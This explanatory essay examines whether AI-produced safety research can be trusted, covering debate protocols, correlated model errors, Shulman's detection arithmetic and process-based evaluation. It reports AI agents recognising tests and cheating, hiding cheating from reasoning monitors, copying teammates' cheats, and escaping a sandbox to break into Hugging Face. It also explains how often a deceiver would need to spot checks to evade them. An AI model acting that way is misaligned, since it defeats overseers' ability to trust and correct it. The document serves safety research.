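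Suppose, for example, that a dishonest debater claims a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. A quick test can prove that the number is not prime without revealing its factors, so the honest debater knows that at least one of the million claims is false. Finding which one would require factoring the number, which would take ordinary computers far too long. The dishonest debater doesn't know which claim is false either. If the honest debater disputes a range at random, it will almost certainly pick one that contains no factor, and lose.

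In this example, the honest debater could win by showing the judge the quick test. A dispute about research may have no such test, and the debater might know from long experience that a conclusion is wrong without being able to demonstrate it.

The judge has no good rule for these cases. If the judge accepts an argument whenever nobody finds a specific flaw, dishonest debaters can win by making their arguments long and complicated. If the judge instead rejects an argument whenever the opponent insists it contains a flaw somewhere, dishonest debaters can defeat any long argument, even a sound one.

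#### Prover-estimator debate

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). It gives the two sides different jobs:

1. The prover breaks its main claim into smaller ones.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
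4. The two sides repeat the process for the claim in question, until it is simple enough for the judge to decide.

The estimator can win without finding the flaw. In the prime-number example, it can give each range a one-in-a-million chance of containing the smaller factor. These estimates add up to certainty that the factor is in one of the ranges, which implies that the number is not prime. To win, the prover would have to identify a range where the estimate is wrong in a particular direction. It cannot do this reliably because it doesn't know where the factor is either.

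But a dishonest estimator could give the same answers when the number is prime. The correct probability for every range would then be zero, and each estimate would be too high by only one in a million. The judge would need an enormous number of checks to detect such a small difference, so an honest prover would lose with this argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem therefore requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates must not change the conclusion. A chain of 100 steps that must all be true is not stable. If the estimated probability of each step drops from 100% to 99%, and the steps are independent, the probability of the conclusion falls to 37%. The same drop would leave the conclusion almost certain in an argument that needs only a majority of 30 separate experiments to be right.

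For stable arguments, the theorem guarantees that an honest debater can win using roughly as much computing power as its opponent. This removes the advantage that Barnes and Christiano identified. The theorem does not show how often true conclusions in research have stable arguments, or whether an AI could find them. Many proofs are long chains in which every step is necessary, although Lean can check those without a debate. An empirical case that a lie detector works might be more stable if it combined many different tests. The guarantee also assumes that the judge answers the simple questions at the end correctly, and that training produces debaters that play well, because a debater that has not learned to win might argue badly for the right answer.

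### Errors that the helper shares

An AI critic adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the judge or the author. Suppose a human reviewer misses 40% of serious errors and a critic misses 20%. If their misses were independent, only 8% of errors would get past both. If the critic missed only errors that the reviewer also misses, 20% would get past both, and the reviewer would catch nothing the critic missed.

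AI systems seem to share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

Mueller found a similar pattern in paper reviews. The AI reviewers' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers, so the combined scores of eight models were only as good as those of 2.4 to 3.0 people. Even together, the eight models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised. Mueller tried six remedies, including a more varied set of models and instructions that discouraged conformity, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the scores.

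Shared errors can also affect the final decision. Newsroom America reports that Mueller's study had nine AI systems decide whether to accept papers. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Conferences make mistakes too, and the human reviews had informed the conference's decisions, so some of this difference would appear even if both sets of reviews were equally good. The count of missed weaknesses has a similar bias because it gives the models no credit for problems that only they noticed.

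The overlap is probably greatest when the author and the critic are copies of one model. If the agent that wrote the lie-detector paper believes that instructed lies are a fair substitute for other lies, a critic built from the same model will probably believe it too. Two copies in a debate might argue about the test script and never dispute that assumption, so the judge would have no reason to question it. A critic from another company may help, since GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 disagreed about the integrity of eight of the 30 papers that both judged. But Kim and colleagues' results suggest that such a critic would still share many of the author's errors.

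Copies of a model could be even less useful as critics if the model is strategically deceptive. If it hides a flaw to stop researchers from building a working lie detector, a critic with the same aim might recognise the flaw and not report it. Debate is meant to prevent this by rewarding each side for exposing the other, but that works only if the systems put winning the debate ahead of their shared aim.

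A developer can plant errors and count how many both the person and the critic miss. Multiplying their separate miss rates would underestimate this overlap if the two share blind spots.

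## Research that no judge can check directly

Developers can plant errors or hold back test answers only where somebody already knows what is right. When a company hands its safety research to AI, nobody already knows whether the next model is safe to release, which is the question the company most wants to settle. The company must decide before it has seen how the model behaves when it could do serious harm.

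Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that AI research could mislead a company about whether a model is safe, even if none of the agents intends to deceive it. They consider a company that uses each model to study the safety of the next one. If the evidence looks good enough, the company releases the new model and uses it to study its successor. They assume that the first model has no hidden objective. They focus on a company that wrongly believes it has made a model safe, and leave out the case in which researchers know they have failed.

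### The argument step by step

The argument runs as follows:

1. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be secretly pursuing its own aims. To justify a release, the estimate must be low, and it must also be accurate.
2. Making this assessment involves hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically wrong.
3. Agents that learn from those judgements will make errors that reviewers tend to miss.
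4. Human researchers make such errors too, but those of AI agents will probably be harder to spot.
5. In most fields, later work exposes the errors. In safety research, the company may release a dangerous model before anyone finds them.
6. Agents must therefore do these tasks reliably the first time. Training on human approval cannot ensure this, because approval does not show that the work is right.

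One of the hard-to-supervise tasks is measuring the right thing. Researchers can't safely give a very capable model the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they use stand-ins, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge how much they can infer about the real model from a good result on the stand-in. The company in the lie-detector example makes such a judgement when it treats instructed lies as a substitute for lies a model tells for its own reasons.

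Even work that looks well-defined requires judgements of this kind. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour must choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model does there. Each choice affects how strong the evidence is if the agent finds no bad behaviour.

The claim that people systematically misjudge these tasks is the hardest part of the argument to test, because measuring the error would require correct answers that aren't available. Bowkis and colleagues support it mainly with the history of science, in which whole fields have rejected well-supported ideas or spent years on fruitless ones.

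### Ten papers and one shared assumption

The other hard-to-supervise task is combining evidence, which can go wrong even if every paper is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each offer evidence that the next model is safe but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave.

Suppose the company starts with even odds that its next model is safe. Its agents write ten papers, each reporting a different test with the lie detector. A safe model would pass every test, and an unsafe one would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, each pass doubles the odds that the model is safe, so ten passes raise them to 1,024 to 1.

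But all ten tests assume that the detector can pick up lies the model tells for its own reasons. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it can't, in which case an unsafe model would pass every test too. The probability that an unsafe model passes all ten is then:

0.8 × (1/1,024) + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.2008

A safe model passes all ten with probability 1, so the odds that the model is safe are 1/0.2008, or about 5 to 1. The company would think the chance that the model was unsafe was about one in a thousand, when it was one in six.

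| Favourable papers | Odds of safety if independent | Odds of safety with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |

After the first few papers, further ones add almost nothing, and testing the assumption helps much more. If the company could cut the assumption's chance of failing from 20% to 5%, the same ten papers would give odds of about 20 to 1. Dividing the papers between two detectors that rely on unrelated assumptions, each with a 20% chance of failing, would give roughly the same odds.

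A company that distrusts its agents can't prevent overconfidence just by giving each paper a smaller fixed weight, because agents can produce papers quickly. If the company multiplied the odds by 1.1 for each paper instead of 2, ten papers would bring them to only 2.6 to 1. This would waste some good evidence but would not make the company overconfident. But 100 papers would bring the odds to nearly 14,000 to 1, while the correct figure would still be 5 to 1.

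These sums are easy because the example specifies the shared assumption and its chance of failing. In practice, reviewers may not notice that the papers share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents share weights and training data, reviewers share biases, and research projects share methods. A group of papers can also be linked even if no two of them are. The links can change suddenly, for example if a new model learns to interfere with its own training, which would undermine every paper that assumed it couldn't.

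One proposal is to borrow Bayesian belief networks from safety engineering to map how the probability of each claim depends on the others. Another is for an agent to condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Developers would score these by how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People could then read everything that mattered, but the new studies could score well while repeating a mistake that all the originals shared.

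### Are AI errors harder to spot?

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why reviewers might miss more errors in AI research than in human research. The best supported is optimisation pressure, which made errors harder to spot in the experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. Human scientists also want to please reviewers, but training can directly adjust an AI after every review to make its work more likely to win approval.

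AI agents may also make mistakes that would not occur to a person. An agent might store a test for hidden objectives in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test what the researchers were looking for. A reviewer who saw the file name could fix that at once. But models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so the style of an AI-written test might also reveal that it is a test. A reviewer probably wouldn't think to check for this.

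People may be unable to follow some AI arguments because they rely on unfamiliar concepts or on patterns learned from enormous amounts of data. Mathematicians can accept a proof they can't follow if the program Lean checks it, but no such program exists for checking the conclusion that a model is safe.

Agents will also give reviewers more to read, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the agents' mistakes are likely to be more alike. Errors could spread further once agents choose what to measure. People now design most of the measures, such as the 0-to-1 score in Anthropic's experiment. If an agent designs a flawed measure, every later study that tries to improve scores on it will inherit the flaw.

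In some ways, though, AI research is easier to inspect. Agents can leave complete logs, developers can rerun an agent from the same starting point, and AI reviewers now find far more planted errors than human reviewers did. These advantages help mostly with mistakes in carrying out or reporting an experiment, and less with a poor choice of stand-in, the kind of error that most concerns Bowkis and colleagues.

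### How human science corrects itself

Human scientists also make systematic errors, and science has made enormous progress anyway. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They gave up the idea after the Michelson-Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics could advance without judges who were right from the start because researchers kept building on ideas, testing them and discarding those that failed.

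This works less well where ideas are hard to test. Bowkis and colleagues give psychology as an example, and note that a field can become less reliable for a time. They think safety research is worse off, because a mistaken assessment could lead to a catastrophe before anyone corrects it.

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin (2026) explains the difficulty as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. In drug development, for example, a petri dish test can't harm a patient, but it may not predict whether the drug works. Giving the drug to a patient is far more informative but may kill them.

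Developers who want an AI that makes money can move gradually from one end of this range to the other by letting it trade with virtual money, then with real money, and eventually run a company. Each step is riskier than the last, but the developers can survive a loss and learn from it. Similarly, a poor idea for making AI more capable eventually leads to disappointing benchmark scores. Safety research has no equivalent of the final step, because nobody can release a dangerous superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then adjust the training.

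Griffin thinks much depends on how far lessons from today's models apply to far more capable ones, and on whether models improve smoothly or in jumps. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a bad assumption may cause minor failures before a serious one. For example, users might catch a weak model in a lie that the company's detector had missed, and the company could correct the detector before much harm was done. The company would not get this warning from a model that is good at avoiding discovery. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch.

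The history of science therefore shows that research by flawed judges can sometimes be trusted. It is much less reassuring about a conclusion whose first decisive test is the release of a powerful model. Physicists were wrong about the aether for decades without causing serious harm, but an error about such a model could do serious harm before anyone corrected it.

### Training on work that people can check

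One way to get reliable work on uncheckable questions is to train an AI on questions people can check, and rely on its honesty and skill carrying over. Clymer (2025) defends a version of this, which he calls training for truth-seeking, in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*.

In his proposal, graders don't need to know the answer to a question, because they score how an agent reaches its conclusions, for instance whether it responds sensibly to evidence and identifies important uncertainties. Developers choose questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, so that the agent can't score well just by agreeing with them. Developers also train several agents under slightly different conditions. When the company has to decide whether to release a model, these agents research and debate the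 question and give a combined answer.

Clymer compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who guide a stone that is already moving. The agents don't have to be perfect either. He argues that trusting them is no worse than trusting the human researchers they replace, as long as the agents reach better conclusions than people would and are about as earnest.

His argument depends on the agents not being seriously misaligned at the start, for example by caring mainly about their scores, and on their staying that way as their research becomes harder. He suggests that agents could monitor one another and correct any drift. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a similar hope that AI systems which start out good enough will make their successors better. Its author guesses that, after a good start, such systems would have more than a 90% chance of managing the risks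 with only about a month's lead over other dangers. But the essay also warns that a rushed handover would be hugely risky, and that people can't effectively check whether the systems are doing this job well.

#### Why carry-over is hard to measure

As with reward-seeking, an agent that reports whatever its judge will accept looks just like an honest one on every question the judge can check. Clymer recognises this problem and says it is plausible that AI will flatter its judges heavily by default.

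Bowkis and colleagues give the example of developers who want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. The developers might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since predictions are easy to score. If those tests don't measure honesty well, the agent will become good at predicting a poor measure. To find out whether its skill at prediction carries over to designing experiments, the developers would have to judge the experiments it designs, which they already couldn't do.

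Clymer proposes using past events to test whether agents' good performance carries over to research that no judge can check directly. Developers could leave everything after 2020 out of the training data, then see whether the agents make better forecasts than people and rediscover the main results in major fields. Success would be good evidence of ability but weaker evidence of honesty, because an agent might notice which questions people can grade. One reader of Clymer's essay objected that preventing this would require severely restricting the AI's knowledge, which might cripple it as a researcher.

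A better test would use the tasks Bowkis and colleagues suggest, which experts can judge easily but other people can't. Developers could train an agent on the questions that non-experts can check, with only non-experts as judges, and then have experts grade its work on the harder questions. If the agent misled the non-experts wherever it could, the experts would see it. This would show whether honesty carries over to work that one group can't check, but the experts couldn't test whether it also carries over to work that nobody can check.

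#### Experiments with easy training and hard tests

Current experiments mostly use questions with known answers, and the results are mixed. *Trust Functions* (2026), one of the more encouraging studies, trains a strong model on a weak model's answers, using a learned filter to select which ones to trust. It reports that the strong model performed almost as well as it did when trained on correct answers. The tests covered general knowledge, mathematics and chess, all of which have clear right answers.

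The way harder tasks differ from easier ones also matters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that most ways of training a model on simple versions of a task also improved its performance on more complex versions, but that it was harder to transfer a procedure to a different representation of the task. Using honesty tests on small models to judge a much more capable one could involve both kinds of change.

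Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, made the conditions deliberately harder. One of their methods trained a probe on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge other material. Other methods used no correct labels at all. The researchers tested them on two Llama 3.1 models, using questions with known answers so that they could measure the failures:

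- On school mathematics problems, they added text saying that a character agreed with one of two solutions. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points, while changes of punctuation or tense had much less effect.
- On political statements, they asked whether each one was factually correct. The answers from nearly every method matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.
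- On computer commands, the probe that had trained only on numbers did surprisingly well with the larger model. Given one safe and one malicious sequence, it ranked them correctly 87% of the time, but with the smaller model it managed only 67%.
- On claims about political values, which have no objective answer, the methods were about as confident as they were on mathematics.

No method performed reliably across these challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. The experiments used prompts and probes instead of training the models further, and some of the data was artificial, so other approaches might do better. But Canavan and colleagues warn that a company using such methods on questions without known answers might not notice a failure until it became catastrophic.

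Ability and honesty also don't necessarily improve together. *K-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on real requests for scientific work and found overclaiming in 6.4% to 68.2% of assessments, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5 and a GPT-5.6 model had nearly equal overall scores, but their overclaiming rates were 32.6% and 9.7%, respectively. The two models with the lowest rates came from the same family, which suggests that training can reduce overclaiming, although the benchmark can't show what kind of training made the difference.

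Training on checkable tasks can teach a model to make claims it can't support. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a way to predict, before training, whether a reward will have this effect, along with a training schedule that avoids it. The tests used small open models on code, school mathematics and an artificial task. Nobody has yet tested whether the prediction holds for larger models or open-ended work.

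### Judging the process as well as the output

If a judge can't tell whether a piece of research is right, evidence about how the AI produced it may help. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith uses a string theory textbook to illustrate the difference between evaluating output and evaluating process. An output-focused judge reads the book and tries to understand its claims, while a process-focused judge looks at the reputations of the professors who wrote it and at how other experts reviewed it.

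Most judgements combine the two. Suppose a detective believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detective is also relying on a belief about the process, that this suspect couldn't invent such a good story. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager's code review might catch honest mistakes but miss bugs an employee hid on purpose. The review would still be adequate if the manager had good reason to believe that the employee wasn't hiding any.

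For AI, Carlsmith describes two main sources of evidence about the process. One is studying how a model's behaviour carries over to new situations. If people can check physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. A good result is some evidence that the model will also do well at level 3, unless it is deliberately misleading its testers. The other is transparency, which includes reading a model's reasoning or examining its internal activity. If researchers could see that a model was really trying to give a correct answer, they would have some reason to trust work they couldn't follow.

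Neither would be enough for the lie-detector project. A sincere agent can still choose the wrong stand-in, just as a sincere physicist could believe in the aether. Good evidence about the process would mainly rule out strategic deception and work shaped to please the judge, but honest errors of judgement would remain.

#### Starting with empirical research

Carlsmith would begin by automating the research that people judge well. He distinguishes three kinds of work by how people evaluate it:

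| Kind of work | How people evaluate it | Example in safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | A clear measure improves | Reducing how often a model cheats on a test |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out why a model gives a false explanation |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing about it | Judging a plan that nobody can test yet |

People have a good record of judging normal science and a much weaker one in fields such as philosophy and futurism, where disagreements can last indefinitely. Carlsmith argues that much safety research is normal science and is in some respects unusually easy to do. Researchers can inspect every part of a model and repeat experiments at computer speed, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

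Once AI can do this empirical work well, developers could use huge amounts of it to improve their methods of judging conceptual research. For example, they could hold back recent results in string theory and see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with AI help. They could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them and test which kinds of assistance help those people catch them. Debate is one of the methods they could study this way. Somebody already knows the right answers in these experiments, so people could judge the results even if they couldn't judge the research the methods are meant for.

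#### The circularity objection

This plan seems circular, because the company would use AI research to develop the methods for deciding whether to trust AI research. Carlsmith replies that people wouldn't necessarily have to do a lot of physics to build an AI that can do physics. Similarly, they might build an AI that is good at conceptual research without first making major conceptual advances themselves. He is cautiously optimistic that empirical research will be enough for this, but accepts that more conceptual work may be necessary.

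He explains in his reply how a company could build such an AI, but the company would also have to know that it had succeeded. *Automation collapse*, an earlier essay from the AI Security Institute, focuses on this problem. If AI agents invent a new way to train safe models, and people check it only by looking at experimental results, the results are reassuring only if the experiments would have exposed an unsafe method. People therefore need an argument that the whole setup, including the agents, the experiments and the measures, would catch a failure. *Automation collapse* concludes that this argument needs as much scrutiny as an argument for a safety method that people designed themselves.

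For instance, agents might invent a new lie detector that passes every test the company has. Before relying on it, the company would need a reason to think a detector that works only on lies a model was told to tell would have failed at least one of those tests. More results from the same tests wouldn't give it that reason. If the agents give one, people have to judge the agents' argument, which is again conceptual research.

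The plan could still help despite this objection, because people would judge one argument about the checks instead of thousands of papers, and could give it far more time and expertise. *Automation collapse* itself accepts that the plan might speed up research considerably. But the argument about the checks is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task of the kind Bowkis and colleagues describe, and a mistake in it would affect every result that relied on those checks.

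## How reliably a system would have to fool its judges

A company that cannot check its agents' most important conclusions can still check much of their other work. An agent that deliberately falsified research would have to get past all of those checks. In a June 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* and *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman argued that getting past them all would be extraordinarily difficult.

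### Shulman's argument

Shulman had in mind AI systems that secretly aim to take control from people while doing safety research for them. He thinks people could still get useful research out of such systems, and his argument has four premises:

1. The system has to look good wherever people check. Training pushes it to deliver whatever people rate highly, even if the task is to plan the suppression of a robot rebellion.
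2. Training on one bad output changes every copy. If people penalise the bad outputs in a sample, the next version of the model behaves differently everywhere.
3. The system can't always tell when people would catch it. Developers can build situations that look like a safe chance to cheat but are really tests.
4. People can confirm more than they can produce themselves.

To illustrate the last premise, Shulman imagines an AI at the keyboard of a computer with no network connection. The AI must break through the computer's security and make a blue banana appear on the screen. Anyone can see whether the banana appears, even without understanding how the AI did it. Researchers could likewise train an AI to lie about questions with known answers and test whether their lie detector still worked.

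A deceptive system also has to invent consistent reasons for its steps, whereas an honest one can remember why it took them. If a deceptive system knows when it would break the rules, people can ask it to propose experiments that would reveal this, then reward the proposals that work. Shulman calls this "a profound vulnerability" that no human conspiracy has had to deal with.

He still put the chance of an AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day.

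### Spies, criminals and training

Patel offered the counterexample of a communist spy in the Manhattan Project who did good research to keep the job while passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Shulman replied that the spy was not there to sabotage the research, and that no one adjusted the spy's brain after each piece of work to make helpful behaviour more common.

He drew a similar contrast with policing. If the police caught only one crime in a million, criminals would ignore the risk. People who read 1,000 outputs from billions of AI copies also see a tiny share of the output, but they can use what they find to change all the copies.

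Training also reinforces outputs that people wrongly approve. If a judge catches 5% of false papers, the other 95% earn the same reward as sound work, and this changes every copy of the system too. By the threshold given earlier, with a penalty of 1, honest attempts would have to succeed more than 90% of the time to earn more reward on average than false papers. A judge that weak is useful mainly if the developer stops to investigate when the judge catches a false paper, instead of just recording a low score.

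Patel also objected that a very capable AI might bide its time, and that a person who received an electric shock whenever a lie detector went off might just become a better liar. Shulman answered that researchers can test whether training defeats a detector, and that a failure would be a valuable warning. Cundy and Gleave later ran such a test, and their models learned either honesty or evasion, depending on the training conditions.

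Patel also asked how people could judge ideas they barely understood. Shulman said there was plenty of safety research that people could have done themselves but hadn't, because only a few hundred people worked on the problem. He would also rather have many smaller models work on separate pieces of a problem than one highly intelligent model, since it would be harder for each smaller model to do serious damage unnoticed.

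Patel asked whether an AI that learned honesty where people can catch its lies would stay honest where it knows they can't. Shulman conceded that this is "not logically necessary". He said training would quickly remove compulsive lying, but might leave a system that is honest unless it concludes from many consistency checks that it can get away with a lie. Such a system would be very hard to distinguish from an honest one.

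### The arithmetic of repeated checks

Suppose a judge has probability d of catching each false output, and that the checks are independent. The chance of catching at least one of n false outputs is:

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

A judge that catches 5% of false outputs would miss 95 out of 100 on average, but would still have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one.

| Chance of catching each false output | 10 checks | 100 checks | 1,000 checks |
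|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 19,500 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

The last row shows how rarely a reliable deceiver could be caught. To have a 95% chance of getting through 1,000 checks, it needs (1 − d)¹⁰⁰⁰ to be at least 0.95, so d, its chance of being caught on each check, must be below about 1 in 19,500. Even a poor judge catches most kinds of error far more often than that.

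However, the formula applies only to checks of false outputs. If a system falsifies one output in 1,000 and the judge checks outputs at random, a judge with a 5% catch rate has a 1 in 20,000 chance of catching a false output on each check. The system would meet the standard without being especially good at hiding anything. Shulman claims only that a thousand random samples force AIs to behave well more than 99% of the time, which still allows a rare but important lie. To find rare lies, he proposes putting the system in situations designed to tempt it, because random sampling would seldom find them.

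#### A shared blind spot

The checks may also fail together. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the system's falsehoods are of a kind that none of the judges can see. With a 5% catch rate otherwise, the chance of exposure is:

0.7 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

The chance of detection reaches 69.6% after 100 checks, and further checks can't raise it above 70%. If the company could add a second group of judges with a separate 30% chance of a blind spot, the maximum would rise to 91%.

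This also limits how much a clean record can reassure the company. If the company initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its system is falsifying work, thousands of clean checks should lower that to about 3%, because they rule out only the kinds of falsification that the judges can detect. More checks of the same kind would not lower it further, just as papers that share an assumption soon stop adding evidence.

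#### False alarms

A flag is weak evidence if the judge flags sound work almost as often as false work. Suppose the judge flags 5% of false outputs and 4% of sound ones. Over 100 checks, a system that always lies has a 99.4% chance of at least one flag and a system that never lies has a 98.3% chance, so the company would learn almost nothing from seeing a flag.

Counting flags would eventually help the company distinguish the liar from the honest system. The liar averages five flags per 100 checks and the honest system four, so the company would need about 2,500 checks for a good chance of telling them apart. It would also have to know the judge's false alarm rate precisely.

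The problem disappears if someone can confirm each flag, as people can with many of the flaws that AI critics point out.

### Can a system tell when people are checking?

A system that behaves honestly whenever it recognises a check has a much better chance of staying hidden. Suppose it recognises 99% of checks and lies in the rest, and the judge catches 5% of those lies. It then has a 4.9% chance of being exposed over 100 checks and a 39% chance over 1,000. To have a 95% chance of getting through 1,000 checks undetected, it would have to recognise all but about one check in 975.

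Current models sometimes recognise tests, though far less reliably than that. Snorkel AI (2026) looked for signs of this in agents' transcripts on Senior SWE-Bench, its set of software engineering tasks. It found them in 49.0% of trials with Claude Fable 5, 16.7% with Claude Opus 4.8, 6.0% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.0% with GPT-5.5. The true rates could be higher, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

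According to Snorkel AI, the agents that recognised a benchmark tended to explore ways to cheat on it, most often by looking for an existing solution. A careful deceiver would instead hide such behaviour when it suspected a test. But the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 suggests that newer models may be getting better at recognising tests, which would weaken Shulman's third premise.

### What happens after a catch

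Someone also has to recognise that a caught falsehood was deliberate. If the company in the lie-detector example found the wrong file name, it would probably assume an innocent mistake and correct the script. Suppose investigators recognise deliberate deception in only a tenth of the false outputs that the judge catches. The chance of recognising it within 100 checks falls from 99.4% to 39%, and it would take more than 1,000 checks to get back to 99.4%. If nobody recognised the deception, training would still penalise the output, but nobody would investigate the system's other work.

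Even an obvious incident can be difficult to investigate. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI risks, investigated the incident. It had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so it had to leave much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". The data also lacked a small part of the agents' activity.

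#### Honesty or caution

A penalty for lying can teach a system to be honest, or to lie only when it won't be caught. Shulman says that mistaken judges encourage lying when it won't be caught. His example is the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle that many people get wrong. If people penalise the correct answer, training pushes the system from always being honest towards being honest only when its judges would object to a lie.

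Experimental evidence supports this worry. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites work by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to check a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. The monitor worked until the researchers made its verdict part of the reward. Under strong optimisation, the model then kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in the reasoning. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that concealment can also arise when developers penalise only a model's final actions, and that it can carry over to new tasks.

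Warnings can have mixed effects too. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. The strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the system that ran the test, so a developer who monitored only web searches would have overestimated the improvement. Because the experiment varied instructions and not training, it can't show what models would learn from being penalised for cheating.

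#### Cheating that spreads between agents

Shulman's second premise also requires developers to train on the cheating they catch. Until they do, other copies of the system may learn from it. Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6-Luna. The agents received programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy a test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

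When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' code and see whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each submission. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats, making it an excellent judge by the arithmetic above. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it (34%) went on to cheat. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

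The models' weights stayed fixed, so the experiments did not test whether training on the rejected cheats would have stopped the cheating. They show that detection alone may not be enough, because other agents can learn how to cheat from a record of someone else's cheat. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat might have been the first method an agent had seen that passed.

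In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no work was labelled as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of all agents that cheated after three rounds was 12% when honest agents posted warnings and 30% when they didn't. Because cheating spreads this way, checks on different agents are not independent. A judge that recognises the cheat will probably find it in a few samples, but if the judge doesn't recognise it, the same false result may appear throughout the team's work.

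The effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so it is still unknown how easily cheating spreads in open-ended research.

### Wrong work without a deceiver

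Shulman's argument is about systems with something to hide. John Wentworth objects that an AI can produce plausible but wrong research without a hidden aim or any manipulation. An argument that sounds good to a particular group of researchers is often easier to find than one that solves the problem, so an AI searching for an acceptable answer will usually find the good-sounding argument first.

He compares such work to AI-generated pictures of baby peacocks with fanned-out tails. Real chicks look nothing like that, but a person who has never seen one has no reason to doubt the picture. Comparing the picture with a real chick would show that it is wrong, but nobody can make the equivalent comparison for a superintelligence before it exists.

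One reader replied that an AI at least as good as a human researcher would know when its work was bad, and that to fool people it would have to think about their psychology. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that a model trained to predict text might write excellent research in response to one prompt and mediocre research in response to another that led it to predict what a mediocre researcher would write. It would not need to compare the mediocre version with anything better. He also asked why an AI would try to prevent such errors if doing so earned no extra reward.

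None of the difficulties that Shulman describes applies to this kind of error. The agent has no secret to leak and no false story to maintain, and a lie detector would find nothing if the agent believed its own conclusion. Tempting it with a chance to cheat wouldn't expose the error either.

Catching an honest error is also less informative than catching a lie. One deliberate lie is a reason to suspect everything the system has written, but an honest error may be unrelated to any others. Suppose an agent has written 1,000 papers, 100 of which contain unrelated honest errors, and a judge has a 5% chance of catching each one. The judge will almost certainly catch at least one, as Shulman's argument requires, but about 95 wrong papers will remain. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, thinks such honest incompetence could be more dangerous than cheating because people notice it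 less easily.

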